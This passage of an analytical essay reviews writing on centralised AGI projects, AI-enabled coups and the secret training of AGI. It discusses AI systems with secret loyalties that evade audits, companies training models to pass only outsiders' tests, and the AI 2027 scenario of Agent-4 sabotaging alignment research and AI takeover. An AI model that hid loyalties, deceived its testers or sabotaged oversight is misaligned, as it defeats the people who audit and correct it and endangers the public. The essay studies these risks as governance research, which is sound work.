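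Xavier O'Rourke, commenting on a copy of Forethought's paper posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. He said a badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one, and that a single project would probably be managed worse than the best of several competing companies. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralising would slow progress, but said she might change her mind if the central project had far more computing power.

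O'Rourke's argument is more convincing for a merger than for the other kind of centralisation, in which the government shuts down every company except the leader. In that case, the best-run company would keep its managers and receive the other companies' chips. It would still lose the pressure to stay well run, but the effects would take time to appear.

One reader pointed out that a central project could stop and investigate if it saw a warning sign, such as a model that seemed to be scheming against its developers. Another thought one project would be easier to stop than many, and Hadshar agreed. So even if we knew whether a central project would reach a given level of AI sooner or later than competing companies, we still wouldn't know whether it would stop when it should.

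### Is centralisation inevitable?

Aschenbrenner had presented a government project as inevitable. Hadshar and Davidson agreed that if centralisation were inevitable, people should try to improve it, but in an appendix they answered three arguments that it is inevitable.

The first argument is that training will become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Forethought replied that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If a project costs 100 and AGI earns 250 in total, two projects can each take 125 and make a profit. A third would stay out because it would reduce each project's share to 83. If AGI earns only 150, two projects would take 75 each and lose money. A second project is therefore profitable only if total revenue is more than double the cost of one project.

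This assumes that competition leaves total revenue unchanged, but it usually lowers prices. If a second project drove total revenue down from 250 to 180, each would get 90 and lose money, although 250 is more than double the cost of one project. A second project therefore needs total revenue of at least twice that cost, and may need much more. But companies can charge more if their products differ, and investors may accept losses for years in the hope of winning later.

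Hadshar and Davidson added that several projects might produce enough new ideas to justify the extra spending. Even if a single project were more efficient, markets don't always reach the most efficient result. They also expected antitrust law to hinder a monopoly. That is a good reason to think companies won't merge on their own, but antitrust law would be a much weaker obstacle to a merger the government wanted, since the Defense Production Act can protect companies that cooperate under an approved agreement.

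The second argument is that one project will win anyway. Once AI automates AI research, the leader might improve so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Davidson tends to define as permanent control of more than 99 per cent of the world's economic output. Hadshar and Davidson were very concerned about this but thought governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The law could require the leader to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of any model that took a tenth as much effective computing power to train as its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. If it grew tenfold every year for the best models, selling the weights would limit the leader's advantage to about a year.

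They thought such measures could reduce the risk to "very low levels, if implemented well". That would be difficult, because officials would have to enforce the rules against the most capable organisation in the world while its power was growing fastest. Selling weights to several companies would also give thieves more places to steal them from. The rules also depend on the government wanting to restrain the company, so they offer little protection if the president is on the leader's side.

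The third argument is that AGI matters too much to national security for the government to leave it to private companies. Hadshar and Davidson agreed that the government would want to be heavily involved, but said it could use defence contracts or partnerships with several companies. The commenter who expected officials to take control of the companies doubted that the officials would merge them. He thought merging would slow development, and that the incoming Trump administration believed this too.

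Hadshar and Davidson still considered centralisation plausible, and they recommended work that would help either way, such as better security and ways to detect secret loyalties. One commenter agreed because he expected the president and a few close advisers to decide whether to centralise, with little influence from outsiders. He thought officials lower down would settle the details, and that they would be easier to reach and have more time to listen. His advice would work less well if the president wanted the project under his own control, because he would then care about the details too and could overrule the officials who had written the safeguards.

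## The 2025 report on AI-enabled coups and control by the executive

Hadshar and Davidson had opposed centralising mainly because it would concentrate power, but in 2024 they said little about how a small group would take over a country. In April 2025 they and Lukas Finnveden addressed that question at much greater length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, arguing that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, including the United States.

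Davidson distinguishes between military and executive coups. In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government by force. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the limits on his power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview some months after the report, he called Venezuela the best example of an executive coup from start to finish. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. He thought mature democracies had held up well against military coups but less well against executive ones. Executive coups are the more relevant kind for an AGI project run from Washington, because the person best placed to misuse it would already be running the government.

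### Why rulers need other people

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, says that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. If AI did this work on a dictator's orders, the dictator would no longer depend on those supporters.

Even supporters who like a leader limit what he can do. Davidson pointed out that the leader has to give them reasons to back him, so he needs a plausible ideology and can't grab power too openly. Supporters can also stop cooperating. Davidson mentioned a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back, because much of society was unhappy with how they governed and the leaders needed the rest of the country to keep working.

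Reducing the number of people needed to carry out an illegal order would matter long before AI could replace all of them. Suppose an order has to pass through 20 officials, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If AI does the work of 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each official decides independently. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal can encourage more, and a few prosecutions can silence the rest.

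A plotter doesn't need most of the army either. In *Seizing Power*, which Davidson drew on, Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid a bloodbath and so join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters' main task is to make everyone believe the coup has already succeeded. They capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, and the lack of open resistance seems to confirm it. With a tenth of the troops, they can beat a majority that would have resisted if its members had known how many others opposed the coup.

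Davidson thought this would apply to machines too. If a tenth of the military's AI systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough to carry out the coup. Building military AI to stay out of politics is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three ways advanced AI would add to the ordinary risk of a coup. One is singular loyalty, where AI systems are openly built to obey one leader above the law and institutions. This arrangement suits a head of state, who has the authority to decide whom government systems obey and can publicly defend it as a normal chain of command.

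Secret loyalty, which Hadshar and Davidson had warned about in 2024, is hidden from the institution that the AI appears to serve. It is more useful to a company chief or the head of a government project, who couldn't openly demand the army's obedience, but it is much harder to arrange. The loyalty has to go undetected in tests by customers and by employees with better tools, and the company's training data records might expose it. Someone could also find it years later by running a new test on a stored copy of the weights. Military equipment would probably run on hundreds of specialised systems, so the original model would have to pass on its loyalty while designing them, without contractors noticing. Davidson thought this might be impossible.

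Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. A company has it by default because it can use a model before anyone else, whereas a president would have to intervene in development to get it. People with this access could get better advice than their opponents on persuasion, hacking, weapons and political strategy. Davidson expected AI to become good at persuasion before long-range strategy, because developers can train a model on a great many conversations but get little clear feedback on complicated political plans.

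He was much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal systems installed in the government and the army. The alternative is a hidden automated factory that builds overwhelming weapons, which requires far stronger assumptions about what superintelligence could do. By contrast, he thought singular loyalty could be enough without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious for a president who commands an obedient robot army.

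### From an order to control of the state

In one of the report's scenarios, a president orders AI systems across the executive branch to put his directives first. Davidson gave a similar example in the interview, in which the United States hurries to put AI into its armed forces during tension with China. The president says that military AI naturally follows the commander-in-chief, and he can present this as existing practice because drones have never checked whether their orders are legal. Critics object that it would let him stage a coup, but he has many supporters and a record of punishing opponents, and the policy goes ahead.

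Opponents have their best chance at this stage, because people still do most of the government's work. Congress could forbid such an order by law, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses. It would be easier to attach a condition to money the president needs. The officials who buy and configure the systems could object, resign or warn Congress, and Davidson thought they would be better placed to interfere than commanders in the field. A company could refuse to supply a model without safeguards. The courts might strike the order down. Davidson thought the Constitution was clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military, but he wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading would make a robot army loyal to the president illegal.

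The order matters more once AI does the agencies' work. Suppose the president wants tax audits of the people who fund his opponents. Federal law forbids a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer, and it requires tax officials who receive such a request to report it. A human official might refuse, delay or go to the press. A system that puts the president's directives first would start the audits and report nothing. An official who disagreed could not use a different AI, because only the government's system would have the legal authority to act.

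Congress and the courts would then have less power over the executive. When Congress withholds money, federal workers go unpaid and the public notices, but AI systems keep running as long as someone pays for the computing. Judges could still order an agency to stop and punish officials who defy them, but there would be fewer officials to punish. The marshals who enforce federal court orders also work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. Congress could impeach and remove the president, but removal only works if armed people and machines stop following the president's orders.

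Soldiers are the last obstacle, and Davidson considered them the clearest case of what AI would change. American troops are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would have little chance of getting their help with a coup. But he could order loyal machines to clear a protest without needing anyone's agreement. Davidson didn't expect a massacre, since the president would want people to keep seeing him as legitimate and would only need to send the protesters home. The president would ignore more and more limits, and fire or jail people who refused to go along, until it was clear that nobody could stop him.

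There may be no single day when this becomes a coup. The executive can defend each step on grounds such as efficiency or the rivalry with China, and by the time the pattern is obvious, the institutions that could respond may depend on the same systems. That makes contesting the first order much more important than it would otherwise appear.

### One project or several

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought centralising AI development would sharply increase the risk of a coup. As in 2024, they worried that a single project would have the best AI to itself and no rival laboratory to check its models.

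Davidson knew of no case in which a weapons maker had used its own weapons to seize power. He explained that such a firm would need soldiers, whom the army trains and who believe in the rule of law, and would have to collude with several competing suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single AGI project whose systems designed all the military's equipment would remove the competing suppliers. The entire armed forces would then have what Davidson called a "single point of failure".

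The report also finds a serious risk if several companies develop AGI. Their chief executives face few effective checks, and one company could get far ahead of the others once AI automates research. The executive branch could also demand that each company supply AI without safeguards, and Davidson thought a handful of companies might be in a weak position to refuse.

He thought two independent companies would provide much of the protection. Each could test the other's models for secret loyalties. The military could also install both companies' AI in every robot, so that one system controlled it and the other could shut it down. If each company's AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to someone, the chance that both were would be 0.25 per cent, and even then they would probably serve different people.

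Having several suppliers is a much better defence against a treacherous company chief than against executive capture, meaning control by the president or a few officials beyond the effective reach of Congress, courts and staff. If a president orders both companies to supply AI that obeys him, the second system will not shut down the first, because both are doing what their customer asked.

The report advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. People who are very worried about stolen weights or loss of control may accept this advice and still think a central project is already necessary. Davidson was more favourable to some central projects than the advice suggests, telling AXRP that current arrangements are so poor that a project carefully designed to prevent coups could probably improve on them. Later proposals tried to work out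 such designs. But he thought several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

### AI that follows the law

The main remedy for singular loyalty is to build AI that obeys the law instead of a particular person and refuses to help with a coup, no matter who gives the order. For example, the system handling tax records would reject the president's request for audits and report it, as the law requires. Davidson also wanted military systems to answer to many different people, so that no single official could command all of them.

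Requiring AI systems to follow the law isn't enough if the law lets the president control them. Davidson thought it might currently be entirely legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president personally controls the whole executive branch. An AI that accepted this theory might conclude that the law required it to obey him. Congress or the developers would therefore need to add specific prohibitions, for example against using force to prevent an election or punishing a judge for a ruling.

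Some cases will still be unclear. For these, Davidson suggested that an AI could predict what the Supreme Court would decide if the judges were acting in good faith. He added the good-faith condition in case the judges themselves joined a coup. Filan thought good faith would be hard to define, but Davidson replied that AI can work with vague standards, much as people do. That seems right, though whoever trains the system would also influence its idea of what a reasonable judge would say.

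Filan also worried about too much obedience. The United States exists because colonists broke British law, and a perfectly law-abiding army would have sided with Britain. Davidson conceded that this was a good objection and that he hadn't thought much about how often lawbreaking had done good. He gave the example of California illegally declaring independence with wide public support. Even an automated army that stood aside would help one side, so the people who program it will settle such questions in advance, whether they mean to or not.

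He suggested that AI might be told to act wisely in a constitutional crisis instead of always following the letter of the law. But that instruction would be harder to test than a short list of forbidden acts, and easier for a plotter to exploit. A narrow rule against helping anyone seize power would stop the worst cases and leave people to decide most of the others.

Someone also has to check that the government is using the AI it claims to use. Davidson and Filan discussed taking a digital fingerprint, or hash, of a model's weights when training ends and having the chips regularly confirm that the weights haven't changed. Companies could also give copies to a secure outside body, which could examine them years later with better tests. Anyone considering giving a model a secret loyalty would then have to worry about future detection methods too. These checks would also reveal an openly loyal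 system, but they wouldn't stop a president willing to defend it.

A coup also does not require AI that is really under control. A president who wrongly believed that his AI was obedient might still carry out the coup and then lose power to the AI.

### Would strong institutions prevent it?

The best evidence against this concern is that coups are very rare in robust democracies. Davidson's views partly support this. He thought China and Russia were at greater risk than the United States because their leaders had already removed most of the checks on their power.

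In another podcast interview, he replied to 80,000 Hours that democracy is the exception in history. He thought free and healthy citizens had made countries more competitive, but would no longer do so once AI did the work. Hadshar adds that checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, so they may not restrain organisations with huge AI workforces. These are good reasons to doubt that the historical record will hold, but they don't show that American institutions would fail, particularly if Congress acts while the government still depends on its staff.

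A coup also needs physical force, which language models can't supply. AI could replace a large part of the civil service well before robots could replace soldiers and police. During that time a president might have a completely obedient bureaucracy but an army that would refuse to help him. He would have to avoid a confrontation until enough of the army was automated, which would give his opponents time but also give him a reason to hurry. Davidson's scenario is therefore much less plausible with today's weapons than with the fully autonomous ones he expects.

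Filan asked why other people with equally good AI wouldn't use it to stop the plot, or at least to expose it and plan against it. Davidson answered that the government decides which software runs on its robots and in its agencies, so an opposition party might have an excellent AI adviser and still be unable to command any drones. Rival AI therefore protects well against exclusive access but poorly against singular loyalty, unless its owners control something the president needs.

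### Presidents and company chiefs

Davidson saw arguments on both sides of whether the head of an AI company is as likely as a president to seize power. The company head has the best AI by default, but has no legal claim to command the army and would have to keep his plans secret. The president has much less control over how companies train their models, but can act in the open and say he is only doing his job.

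Filan hoped that company leaders would be afraid to give an AI a hidden loyalty, because succeeding would show that AI can hide its goals, and the system might be secretly pursuing goals of its own. Davidson didn't find this very reassuring, because the company might have better tests than any outsider and might train the AI to pass only the outsiders' tests. But he accepted that a plotter would need to spread the AI through the armed forces quickly, before a competitor's system took the same positions, and that fear of losing control might discourage this.

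Reducing the danger of a coup by a company can increase the danger from the government. In December 2025, Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that auditing AI for secret loyalties might weaken companies as a check on the government. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its systems if the government tried to use them to seize power, and an audit would remove it. Similarly, government oversight of companies makes a coup by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunities to abuse their position.

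Hadshar's example is a poor argument against audits, because nobody outside the company could tell a benevolent hidden control from a dangerous one. Davidson similarly said that employees should not secretly sabotage a training run to prevent a coup, because that is too much like planting a secret loyalty. He thought whistleblowing was much better. But Hadshar was right that officials shouldn't be the only auditors, especially when the president is one of the people the audits should guard against.

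### A "very made up" 10 per cent

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI itself was roughly the same.

Davidson thought it quite likely that a few companies would develop superintelligence, that the government could gain a lot of control over it if it tried, and that company chiefs would use their AI to increase their influence. He was less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as giving an AI a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Giving each of these two uncertain steps a 40 per cent chance produces a total of 16 per cent. He then noted that a president and a company chief offer separate routes to a coup, so perhaps the risks should be added and his estimate raised. If each route had a 16 per cent chance and they were independent, the total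 would be about 29 per cent, though Davidson didn't propose that figure.

The estimate is most useful as evidence that Davidson takes the danger seriously. He didn't say by what date a coup might happen, or how much a national project would change the odds. Taken at face value, though, his two estimates leave little room for a merger to raise the risk of a coup. Suppose a merger reduced the chance of AI takeover from 10 to 8 per cent, and a coup would be as bad as a takeover. The merger would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a coup, in the cases where people kept control of AI, rose from 10 per cent to no more than about 12 per cent.

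Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, but he thought additional work on coups would do more good because far fewer people were working on them. He gave coups this priority partly because a dictator with loyal AI might never lose power. Hadshar noted that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies and that the Soviet Union lost an economic competition. A regime that dominated the whole world would face neither threat, though the coup would have to lead to control of much more than the United States.

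By the end of 2025, Hadshar emphasized gradual change more than coups. She described a country that still holds elections, but where parties use biased AI from technology companies to choose their candidates, and whoever promises the best handouts wins. Nobody has a job, so nobody can strike, and the government gets its revenue from the AI industry instead of taxpayers. A small group decides foreign policy and investment without overthrowing anyone. Her central worry was that these changes would make a deliberate power grab easier, because people would have less leverage and might not notice what was happening.

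Qureshi raised the objection that almost everyone would lose from such a future, including many of today's elites, so they ought to unite against it. Hadshar replied that events might move too fast, that wars or unemployment would distract people, and that some of those who could resist might be getting rich. These seem like good reasons to expect a slow response, but they make a permanent failure to respond possible but not likely.

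On this view, audits for secret loyalties would do little about a gradual loss of influence, so Hadshar gave priority to tools that help people understand what is going on, such as AI for checking facts and making forecasts. She also wanted Congress, the courts and investigative journalists to have the most capable AI, so that the executive branch wouldn't be the only part of the state able to use it.

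## The 2025 argument against building AGI in secret

Congress, the courts and the press can restrain an AGI project only if they know what it has built and what its managers have told the system to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued that by default they would not know. He made this argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, the same month as the report on AI-enabled coups. He thought secrecy would leave too few people checking whether the system was safe and let too few people decide what it was for.

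### Why he expected secrecy

Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability. He expected the delay to grow once AI could do AI research, because a company's leaders would fear that an announcement would cause a public backlash, speed up competitors or lead the government to shut the project down. With AI doing most of the research, they would also need far fewer employees, so fewer people could object to a project. In 2018, for example, Google employees publicly opposed Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

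He also expected the company to tell the White House, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But a president who had already agreed to help keep it from China would probably regard the whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit him. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone else in government could stop the project without the president's approval.

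He was describing a private company, but his argument applies more strongly to a national project. The president would know the secret from the start and has the final say over what the executive branch classifies.

### Too few people checking

Some alignment failures lead a system to hide the problem from its developers. Kokotajlo thought that even one such failure could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than its makers and had wide access to their computers, and he expected a hurried project to produce several. He thought a secret project would most likely produce a misaligned AGI that its managers believed was aligned. He pointed out that SpaceX's Starship rockets blew up in tests even though its engineers had well-understood physics and detailed simulations. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a system's goals.

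His odds for the different kinds of misalignment are not much use even as guesses, because they cover seven categories when his list has six, and they add up to 95 per cent.

The case for having more people check a model doesn't depend on those odds. Suppose each researcher who studies a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault. Ten researchers would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding it (1 − 0.99^10), and 500 would have more than a 99 per cent chance. The real gain would be smaller, because researchers who use the same tools tend to miss the same things. Kokotajlo wanted companies to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they were still using internally.

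### Too few people deciding

Someone also has to decide how to use the system. Kokotajlo imagined the armed forces asking it for help with the next war and the company's security team asking it which employees were leaking. Someone would have to decide whether the AI should always obey or should alert the public if its operators became corrupt, and whose side it should take if the company and the government disagreed.

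He worried about this even if the AI was safe and its controllers meant well. They might fear that they would be put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid that. He had once believed that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, and that openness would only make the race worse. By 2025 he thought the race was happening anyway and that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power.

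### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

Two weeks before the post, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how this might happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models named Agent-1 to Agent-5, with a Chinese company, DeepCent, a few months behind. The story has two endings, and in the better one OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a new series called Safer.

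| Date in the story | Who knows | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 200 OpenBrain staff, 50 federal officials and several Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do | Congress, allied governments and the public |
| May 2027 | The president and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3 | Britain's AI safety institute, whose agreement with OpenBrain covers only models released outside the company |
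| August 2027 | China knows the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, and close allies get limited access to Agent-3 | The public, which has only a weaker version of Agent-3 |
| October 2027 | Everyone learns from a leaked memo that Agent-4 exists and may be misaligned | |
| May 2028 (better ending) | The people in charge know that the public version of Safer-4 has instructions to improve opinion of AI | The people using it |

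Of the 200 company staff in January, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment. All 50 officials come from the White House and executive agencies. In May the project sidelines or fires employees sympathetic to AI safety in case they talk, which removes some of the people most likely to object.

The alignment team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its research, and asks the company to stop using it. The company's leaders hesitate until someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress then issues subpoenas. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives without a vote in Congress, by amending an existing defence contract.

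In one ending the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, two members vote differently, so the committee chooses 6 to 4 to slow down, and humanity survives. Both endings follow the same leak. Ten alignment researchers are enough to raise the alarm, but they cannot make anyone act on it. Extra researchers do help in the better ending, where several dozen outsiders join the team and it gathers the evidence that gets Agent-4 shut down.

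After that vote, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the Spec, the written rules for how the AI should behave. Members can also read records of one another's use of the AI, so none can secretly use it against the rest.

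These rules protect the members from each other but do much less to protect everyone else. No legislator or judge has a seat, and few members support the opposition candidate in the 2028 election. The officials presumably work for the president, who would start with about half the seats. The committee still gives both parties equal access to its AI during the campaign, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might expose any favouritism. When the opposition candidate says that Congress should control the AI, the vice-president replies that Congress is too slow.

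In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that the committee would eventually have to give up its power or use its AI to subvert democracy. They didn't recommend this path, and Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the better ending was a "terrifying path". Because he helped write the story, it illustrates his argument but isn't independent evidence for it.

### Protecting the weights without hiding the rest

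Most of this secrecy does nothing to protect the model weights. In the story, Agent-3's weights take up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centres so that a thief would need more than three months to copy the weights. OpenBrain could have published Agent-3's test results and its Spec without making the theft any faster.

The information that a project might hide differs greatly in its value to a rival:

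- Stolen weights give a rival the model itself.
- Training methods help a rival build its own, and many are simple enough to pass on in conversation.
- Test results tell a rival what is possible and how far behind it is, but not how to catch up.
- The Spec is almost useless to a rival. It is very useful to citizens, because it would reveal an instruction to obey one leader above the law.
- Plans vary. A cyberattack on a foreign network has to stay secret, but there is much less reason to hide a decision to use AI for policing at home.

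Publishing the Spec wouldn't prove that the project had trained its AI to follow it. Outsiders would need to test the model, and the project would have to monitor their access to keep them from distilling it.

Kokotajlo went further in July 2026, saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Taken literally, this would include training methods, which he had not asked them to publish in 2025. He proposed it alongside a verified slowdown by the United States and China, which would limit what a rival could do with the methods. Without such an agreement, publishing them would be much riskier.

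### How the Manhattan Project kept its secret

Kokotajlo wrote that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because it feared losing its money, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. The second claim is fair for most members, but a few knew about the project. Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, said the money came from the Army Corps of Engineers' budget and a fund for "Expediting Production". Officials had described the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress approved $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew. The other members, more than 500 of them, could not debate whether to build the bomb because they didn't know they were funding it.

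Four men at first made most of the executive branch's policy on uranium. According to the Nuclear Museum, they were Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall. Wallace learned of the uranium research in July 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

Harry Truman, who succeeded Wallace as vice-president in January 1945, learned nothing about the bomb while he held that office. As a senator, he had led an investigation of war spending, and in 1943 he dropped his questions about the Hanford plant when Stimson asked him to. Stimson first mentioned the new weapon to him on April 12, 1945, hours after Roosevelt's death made him president, and briefed him fully on April 25, about 15 weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Roosevelt had decided whom to tell, and the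 vice-presidency didn't entitle its holder to know.

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures from scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory on a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Groves held on to it until August 1. Truman had not seen it when the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

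Truman might well have ignored the petition, and a Gallup poll that August found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. The petition is good evidence that secrecy kept informed objections from Truman, but much weaker evidence that openness would have changed his mind.

The Manhattan Project also gives little support to Kokotajlo's worry about safety. Before the first test, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and a small group working in secret correctly calculated that it would not. But they understood the physics well enough to do that, whereas Kokotajlo expected the people running an AGI project to settle equally serious questions with fewer calculations and more guesswork.

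Even the Manhattan Project had leaks. Aftergood (2014), who studied government secrecy, reported that it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations. That is about one for every 87 people the project employed at its peak. At that rate, a group of 250 like the one in *AI 2027* would produce about three investigations.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons accepted part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The comparison draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power to order a nuclear launch alone, and some members of Congress have tried to limit it. The head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when the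 president uses it, a released model does its damage later, when other people misuse it.

Gibbons worried about companies releasing dangerous models, while Kokotajlo worried about what they would do with models they kept to themselves. Both can be right, because telling the public about a model is different from letting everyone use it. A government could keep a model off the market if it helps people make biological weapons, and still publish what the model can do, who may use it and what rules it follows.

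The comparison can also make a national project look safer than it is. A nuclear launch is a single act that everyone would notice, and the first use of the bomb made its existence public three weeks after the first test. But a president could use AGI every day to plan, persuade and spy without anyone outside the project noticing.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas the strategic value of AI increases by degrees. Companies also want to spread their models because they make money from them. Keeping a new model secret therefore usually hides a lead of some months, though a government-funded project would have less reason to end the secrecy.

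### Would openness help rivals?

Kokotajlo accepted that publishing test results and safety arguments would give some dangerous people information sooner. But he thought project leaders would exaggerate this harm. He argued that China would learn most of the information by spying, and that the rest would not help it build anything. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview, he reported that security experts at the leading companies assumed China had already penetrated those companies.

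This reply becomes weaker as security improves. In the story, American wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027, and after that a public list of test results would tell China things it could no longer steal. A national project with the security its supporters want would be in the same position and have more to lose from publishing. Smaller rivals without China's spies would learn something new however good the security was.

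Kokotajlo also thought that announcing progress would no longer speed up the race, because rivals were already going about as fast as they could. That is doubtful for China, which showed little sign in early 2026 of an all-out push for AGI. An American announcement might persuade it to start one.

Announcing a milestone could help China choose when to launch the pre-emptive attack that Katzke and Futerman feared. It would also put pressure on Chinese leaders to respond, since they can ignore a spy's report more easily than front-page news. Secrecy is also risky, because a government that can see huge data centres but knows nothing about the models inside may assume the worst. Publishing evidence that the current model can't threaten that government's nuclear forces could reassure it, if it believed the evidence.

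Openness is therefore least risky early on and most risky when a project is close to a decisive advantage, which is also when the domestic public most needs to know about it. If people learn about the project only then, it may be too late for them to judge what they read. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the AI writes the safety arguments for its own release, and critics who find flaws in them are ridiculed.

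### Middle courses

The simplest compromise is to publish capabilities but not methods. As a partial precedent, the War Department published an account of the bomb by the physicist Henry Smyth six days after Hiroshima. It explained the general science and left out the engineering details. Soviet scientists studied it carefully, so even a selective account was of some use to a rival. An AGI project could publish much less about its methods than Smyth did and still tell the public what its systems can do.

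Kokotajlo wanted companies to commit to publishing their best internal results once their models reached a set score on certain tests. Companies would also publish a safety case, a documented argument that the system was safe enough to use, and let employees criticise it in public without prior approval. Chief executives would promise not to build AGI in secret even if they found they could.

Promises to publish results would offer little assurance in a national project, because the president could classify the results or revoke an executive order that required publication. Congress would have to require publication by law and specify which information the president could not classify.

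Another option is to show the secret material to members of Congress entitled to see it. Federal law already lets a president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight members, the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. This reveals almost nothing to a rival, but the eight can do little with what they learn. In 2003, after a secret briefing on a surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because the rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer.

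Overseers of an AGI project would need technical staff and access to both the AI's instructions and the records of how officials used it. In *AI 2027*, the committee could have let a few legislators from each party read the records its own members could see. Those legislators would also need a way to warn the rest of Congress without revealing technical details, such as publishing a short finding that the system puts one official's orders above the law.

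Kokotajlo conceded that even if companies adopted all his proposals, "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make the important decisions, though with many more people contributing to the discussion. In a national project, Congress could go beyond discussion by refusing to fund the next training run until the president changed the instructions, provided it found out about them while the project still needed its money.

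## Proposals for a central project with built-in checks

Several people have designed central AGI projects with checks on the leaders. Each design faces the hard question of what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it is powerful. A project that depends on outsiders for money, chips and staff has good reasons to obey its rules, but it has fewer once AI does most of its work. Congress can refuse to fund the next training run, but that only works while the president needs another one, and other limits may fail in the same way.

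### Seven safety features, mostly for accidents

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should run a central project. She asked how to make one less dangerous if it happened, and proposed seven features:

- reporting rules, and protected channels through which staff can raise concerns
- rules for pausing
- a board that must approve major steps
- auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
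- a division that tracks rival countries and plans for crises
- a separate project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement
- a plan for using AI to do the research, with limits on its authority

Most of these deal with AI that misbehaves or with enemies abroad. She said in a footnote that the concentration of power deserved serious consideration but was outside the scope of her report. She also suggested that a project might tolerate a higher likelihood of concentrated power than of irreversible loss of control.

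Hastings-Woodhouse thought that stopping a power grab by people inside the project might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Either could work against a rogue director but would be little use against a president, who commands the armed forces.

The board, the auditors and the staff channels would restrain a president more, because they could involve people who don't owe him their jobs. Her plan for automated research might also restrain him, although she meant it for safety. She wanted a hard limit on how much AI could speed up research, because if it made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check the work. The limit would keep more people employed in the project, and some of them might refuse an illegal order or report it.

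### A board with authority from Congress

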